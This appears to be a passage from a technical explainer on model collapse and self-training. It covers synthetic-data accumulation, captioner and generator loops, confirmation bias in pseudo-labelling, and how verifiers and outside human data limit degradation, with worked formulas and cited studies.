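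Even when the labelling errors are purely random, no later model in the table is better than the first. Relabelling the same inputs adds noise but no information, so any improvement has to come from new images, a selection step or another source.

### How much protection old data gives

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested accumulation on neural networks. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, had each model write a new set of stories, and trained the next one from scratch. Test error rose when the new stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when they were added to the old ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories that served as real data, so the experiment shows that keeping the original dataset protects later models even when people didn't write it.

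Accumulation worked less well for images. The team trained a small image generator on 200,000 photographs of faces. The error still grew with accumulation, but much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but seemed to lose smaller details, including glasses.

Later summaries, such as *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), treat accumulation as stable in the long run. Other theoretical work is less encouraging. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that the damage generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The damage is generally greater in larger models when the synthetic data differs significantly from the real data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) concludes that a model stays close to the original distribution only if the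 amount of synthetic data is exponentially smaller than that of real data.

Much of this conflict comes from different definitions of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays below some limit, no matter how many rounds follow. A model can meet that standard and still be permanently worse than one trained on real data alone. In their formula, the limit is 64% above the first model's error. For a developer who plans two or three rounds of labelling, the size of the loss matters more than whether it would stay bounded over hundreds of rounds.

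Image-generator developers follow a version of this advice when they keep some original captions alongside the synthetic ones. The original captions, which come from the web, also contain errors, but these are mostly different from the captioning model's errors.

### Captioners and image generators in one loop

In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) tested repeated training on a model's own output, using BLIP-2 as the captioner and Stable Diffusion as the image generator. They started with 1,000 captioned photographs from COCO and retrained all of the models' weights in each of ten rounds. In the simplest set-up, the generator trained on its own pictures with the original captions, and the captioner trained on its own captions with the original photographs. The captioner's loop more closely resembles labelling because the images stayed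 real.

Other set-ups added a model of the other kind to the loop, such as a captioner to write new captions for the generator's pictures. The added model was either *frozen*, meaning its weights never changed, or also trained on the synthetic data.

The team scored pictures with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. They scored captions with BLEU-4, which measures the overlap in words and short phrases with human captions on a scale from 0 to 1. After ten rounds, the results were:

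| Set-up | Pictures: FID (lower is better) | Captions: BLEU-4 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Model trains on its own latest output | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| Model trains on the original model's output every round | 242.1 | 0.039 |
| A frozen model of the other kind joins the loop | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Both models train on the synthetic data | 312.5 | 0.009 |
| A different frozen model of the same kind adds its output | 194.2 | 0.071 |

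Letting both models change gave the worst results. Hu and colleagues explain that each model adapts to the other's errors, whereas a frozen model keeps what it learned from human data. The best results came from adding another frozen model of the same kind, Flux.1 for pictures and MiniCPM for captions. This supports using a labeller from outside the loop, although the newer models may simply have produced better data.

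The differences between captioners are less certain. The scores of 0.017 ± 0.012 and 0.032 ± 0.018 overlap, so a frozen image generator may not have helped the captioner at all. The benefit of a frozen captioner for pictures was clearer, but accurate captions can't be the whole reason. Putting "A bright image of" before every original caption improved the FID from 253.2 to 238.9, almost half of the gain from new captions. The experiment was also very small, and a model trained for ten rounds on 1,000 examples may overfit even if people wrote all the captions.

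Contrary to the collapse that theory predicts for training on generated data, the captioner's vocabulary grew, its captions became more varied, and it became less certain about each next word. The captions kept most of their meaning but became less grammatical and less fluent. The CIDEr score, which gives less weight to grammar, rose until the fifth round, and the CLIP score rose until the third. Both then declined. A short loop may therefore improve how well captions match images, but a developer who stopped after three rounds would have seen little sign that both scores would later decline. BLEU-4 fell early, partly because BLIP-2's captions were longer than COCO's from the start.

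The image generator's pictures became less varied, but their CLIP score kept rising. They gradually lost background objects and details that the captions didn't mention, so what remained matched the captions more closely. A CLIP filter would have ranked these poorer pictures above the earlier ones.

The generator also drifted towards pictures of women when the team asked for people in ten occupations, although the training captions contained no gendered words. The colours had become more saturated over the rounds, and this small distortion, which nobody was monitoring, had shifted the gender balance. When Hu and colleagues reduced the saturation after every round, the balance moved back towards the original for most occupations.

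### The case for self-training

Training on a model's own labels can also work very well, as it did for OWLv2, the detector that was SAM 3's closest rival on one of Meta's benchmarks. Minderer, Gritsenko and Houlsby (2023) described its training in *Scaling Open-Vocabulary Object Detection*. They used an existing detector, which could search an image for any word, to draw boxes on a huge collection of web images, with words from each image's web text as possible labels. They then dropped images without confident boxes and trained a new detector on the rest, more than a billion examples.

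The new detector reached an average precision of 44.6% on rare LVIS classes for which it had seen no human-drawn boxes, compared with 31.2% for the earlier detector of the same size.

This doesn't contradict the regression result, because OWLv2 learned from a vast number of new photographs instead of relabelling the same small set of inputs. The web text also added information that the old detector lacked. For example, someone who posts a picture of a rare bird may name it, so the detector only has to find that bird in the image. The new detector could also average out the old one's random errors over many images. The recipe also allows for a short final stage of training on human-drawn boxes.

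OWLv2 is strong evidence that one round of self-training works at a very large scale. It doesn't show what would happen if the new detector labelled the same images for another model, which then labelled them for a third. The web text would add little new information after the first round, while any systematic errors would remain in the labels. SAM 3 went through many more rounds, but verifiers and people checked the masks.

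### How confirmation bias strengthens a guess

Pseudo-labelling can make a model more confident without giving it new evidence. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a scooter a 60% probability of being a bicycle and a 40% probability of being a scooter. The developer uses the more probable answer, "bicycle", as the pseudo-label. Training on that label then pushes the model to give "bicycle" a higher probability.

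For two classes, a standard training step changes the log-odds of "bicycle" by

η × (1 − p)

where p is the current probability of "bicycle" and η is the step size. If η is 1 and only this photograph affects the result, the probability rises from 60% to 69%, then to 75%, and passes 90% after nine steps. The photograph hasn't changed, and nobody has checked the label. The model has turned a weak guess into a firm belief, which is *confirmation bias*.

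A confidence threshold doesn't prevent this for long. With a threshold of 90%, the scooter would stay out of the training set at first. But if the model has trained on similar scooters that it confidently mislabelled as bicycles, its confidence in "bicycle" may rise for this one too, until the label passes the threshold. The number of accepted labels grows each round, which can look like progress.

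Using the model's probabilities as labels avoids the increase in confidence. If the target is 60% bicycle and 40% scooter, the model already matches it, so training does not change the model. To get any benefit, developers need the labeller and the student to differ in some way. For example, the labeller can process a clear image and the student a cropped or blurred copy. The student then learns to recognise the object under harder conditions, but it still learns the wrong name if the labeller's answer was wrong.

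Pseudo-labelling often works because other photographs also influence the outcome. If the model labels most scooters correctly, training on those labels can help it correct the mislabelled one.

### What a verifier adds

A model may produce the right label but fail to select it. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, showed this with a model trained to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe a matrix. An answer counted as correct if it was within 1% of the true one. When the model kept 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was correct in 60.4% of cases, but the one it rated most probable was correct in only 19.2%. Without the wider search, the model's single best guess was correct in 20.2% of cases, so considering more candidates didn't help when the model made the selection itself.

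A verifier that could recognise the correct candidates would therefore select training data three times as accurate as the model's own choices. It doesn't need to produce any labels, because its decisions to accept or reject candidates add information that the model lacks.

Feng and colleagues calculated how good the verifier has to be, again for a simple classifier. Let p be the share of labels that are wrong, φ the probability that the verifier accepts a correct label, and ψ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. With unlimited data, the new model learns the right classes if p is below

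p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Above the breakdown point p*, the model learns exactly the wrong labels. The formula amounts to a majority vote among the accepted labels. Accepted correct labels make up a share (1 − p)φ of the total, and accepted wrong labels make up a share pψ. The two shares are equal when p = p*.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 labels are wrong. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones keeps 320 correct labels and 120 wrong ones. The breakdown point is 80%, which is above the original 60% error rate, so the new model can learn the right classes. Without a verifier, every label is kept (φ = ψ = 1) and the breakdown point is 50%, so the model would learn the wrong classes from the same labels.

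A verifier that accepts 90% of correct labels and 90% of wrong ones also has a breakdown point of 50%. It discards some of the labels but leaves the proportion that are wrong unchanged. A verifier that shares the labeller's mistakes does roughly the same, however accurate it is on other images. In Vo and colleagues' test, o4-mini gave the wrong number of legs for 97% of the altered animals. By this formula, a verifier for those labels would have to be at least about 30 times as likely to accept a correct label as a wrong one.

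The theorem assumes two balanced classes and a verifier that treats each example independently, so real results will not show this sudden switch from perfect to useless. The team's experiments still support the general point. A language model trained only on news summaries written by Llama 2 did worse than Llama 2, even with more summaries. Models trained on a suitable selection of the generated data outperformed the model that generated it.

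Llama 3 is a stronger model than Llama 2, but it was worse at selecting Llama 2's summaries. Fang, Jose and colleagues similarly found that a CLIP filter's own accuracy didn't predict the quality of the data it selected. A developer can estimate φ and ψ from a few hundred human-labelled examples, and these estimates are a better basis for choosing a verifier than its general benchmark scores.

### When the verifier's beliefs take over

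Feng and colleagues' theorem covers one round of selection. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when the same verifier checks every round. They used linear regression again. Their verifier has its own estimate θ_c of the true weights, and accepts a label y for an input x if

|y − x · θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

It accepts labels that are close enough to its own predictions. The number r sets how far a label can differ from the prediction, and σ_c allows for noise.

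In the short run, this filter can improve the model by removing labels that are far off by chance. In the long run, the model's weights converge to θ_c, the verifier's own estimate. The verifier's strictness affects how fast the weights converge, but not the value they converge to. Unless the verifier's estimate is exactly right, early gains level off and can reverse.

Whether a biased verifier improves a detector depends on how accurate the detector already is. Suppose a verifier scores boxes highest when they extend two pixels beyond the object on every side. A detector whose boxes are ten pixels too wide would improve over the rounds until they were two pixels too wide. A detector that started only one pixel off would get worse until it was also two pixels off.

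Yi and colleagues also found the short-term benefit in a small image generator, which they trained on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained for 40 rounds on its own output. With an outside verifier, the digits became sharper and looked comparable to those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, the digits degraded badly and lost variety. Most labelling projects run far fewer than 40 rounds, so many would stop while a reasonably good verifier was still helping.

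The theory assumes that the verifier never changes and that each model learns only from synthetic data. Fresh human labels can correct the verifier, which moves the point the model converges to. Meta's updates to the SAM 3 verifiers and its human corrections should reduce this risk, as long as the human labels include the kinds of image the verifier gets wrong.

### One outside example per round

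In a June news report, *The internet is full of AI slop*, Caswell (2026) wrote that even tiny amounts of real human data might prevent model collapse. The underlying research is in *Lost in Retraining*, by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025). A later version with a fourth author appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026.

One study examined exponential families, a group of fairly simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. When such a model is trained repeatedly by maximum likelihood on only its own output, it eventually produces just a few possibilities. Adding one outside example in every round can prevent this, even with an enormous number of generated examples. Regularisation, which pulls the model's parameters towards preset values, can also prevent it.

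King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) says that one data point is enough "in all cases", but the 2025 version of the paper says that the effect depends on the model and on where the outside data comes from. It also notes that neural networks work in a very different regime from the models it analyses. The researchers have since found similar behaviour in one simple type of neural network and hope to test larger ones.

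Preventing collapse in this sense is also a low standard. Suppose 10% of real photographs show scooters, and a generator retrains on its own output plus m real photographs in every round. For this case, the formula by Jangjoo and colleagues gives a long-run average of 10% scooters, with a variance of

0.1 × 0.9 / (2m + 1)

With one real photograph per round, the standard deviation of the scooters' share is 17 percentage points. The share would be below 1% nearly half the time and occasionally very high. Scooters never disappear permanently, but a developer who stopped at a random round would often get a model that had almost forgotten them. Keeping the standard deviation to one percentage point would take about 450 real photographs per round.

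The result concerns generated examples, so it doesn't apply directly to labels on real images. A labelling loop already has plenty of real images but lacks correct labels. One human label per round could stop a simple model from drifting at random, but it wouldn't correct a VLM that labels every scooter as a bicycle, especially if that label was for an unrelated object.

### Ignoring what the model already expects

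In September, Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, described a training method that lets models tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they collapse. The method comes from Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*. They observed that a language model assigns higher probabilities to its own text than to unfamiliar text. Their method, *truncated cross-entropy*, therefore ignores every token that the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold γ:

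loss = −log p if p ≤ γ, and 0 if p > γ

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Training then concentrates on less predictable tokens, which helps preserve rare patterns.

The test was more realistic than a loop with no new data, because the team added a fixed amount of fresh human text at each of six stages. The latest model also rewrote the existing dataset at each stage, so the human share fell from 100% to about 15%. The method delayed collapse but did not rule it out. The choice of threshold also matters. In a simple bell-curve example, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the loss of variance considerably, while 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit.

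Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tested the method on language models, small image generators and simple statistical models, but not on classes, boxes or captions for real photographs. Applied to labels, it would skip the confident ones and train on the doubtful ones, which are more often wrong, the opposite of a confidence threshold like TikTok's. This might limit confirmation bias, because a model that already labelled a five-legged dog as four-legged with high confidence would not become more confident, but the method would not correct the mistake.

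Such methods can also change what a confidence score means. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) examined the focal loss, a related method that gives less weight to confident predictions. The focal loss left a self-trained language model underconfident, but rescaling the model's scores by a single number largely fixed this. If a labelling model behaved the same way, a developer who kept the old confidence threshold without rescaling the scores would send people many labels that didn't need checking.
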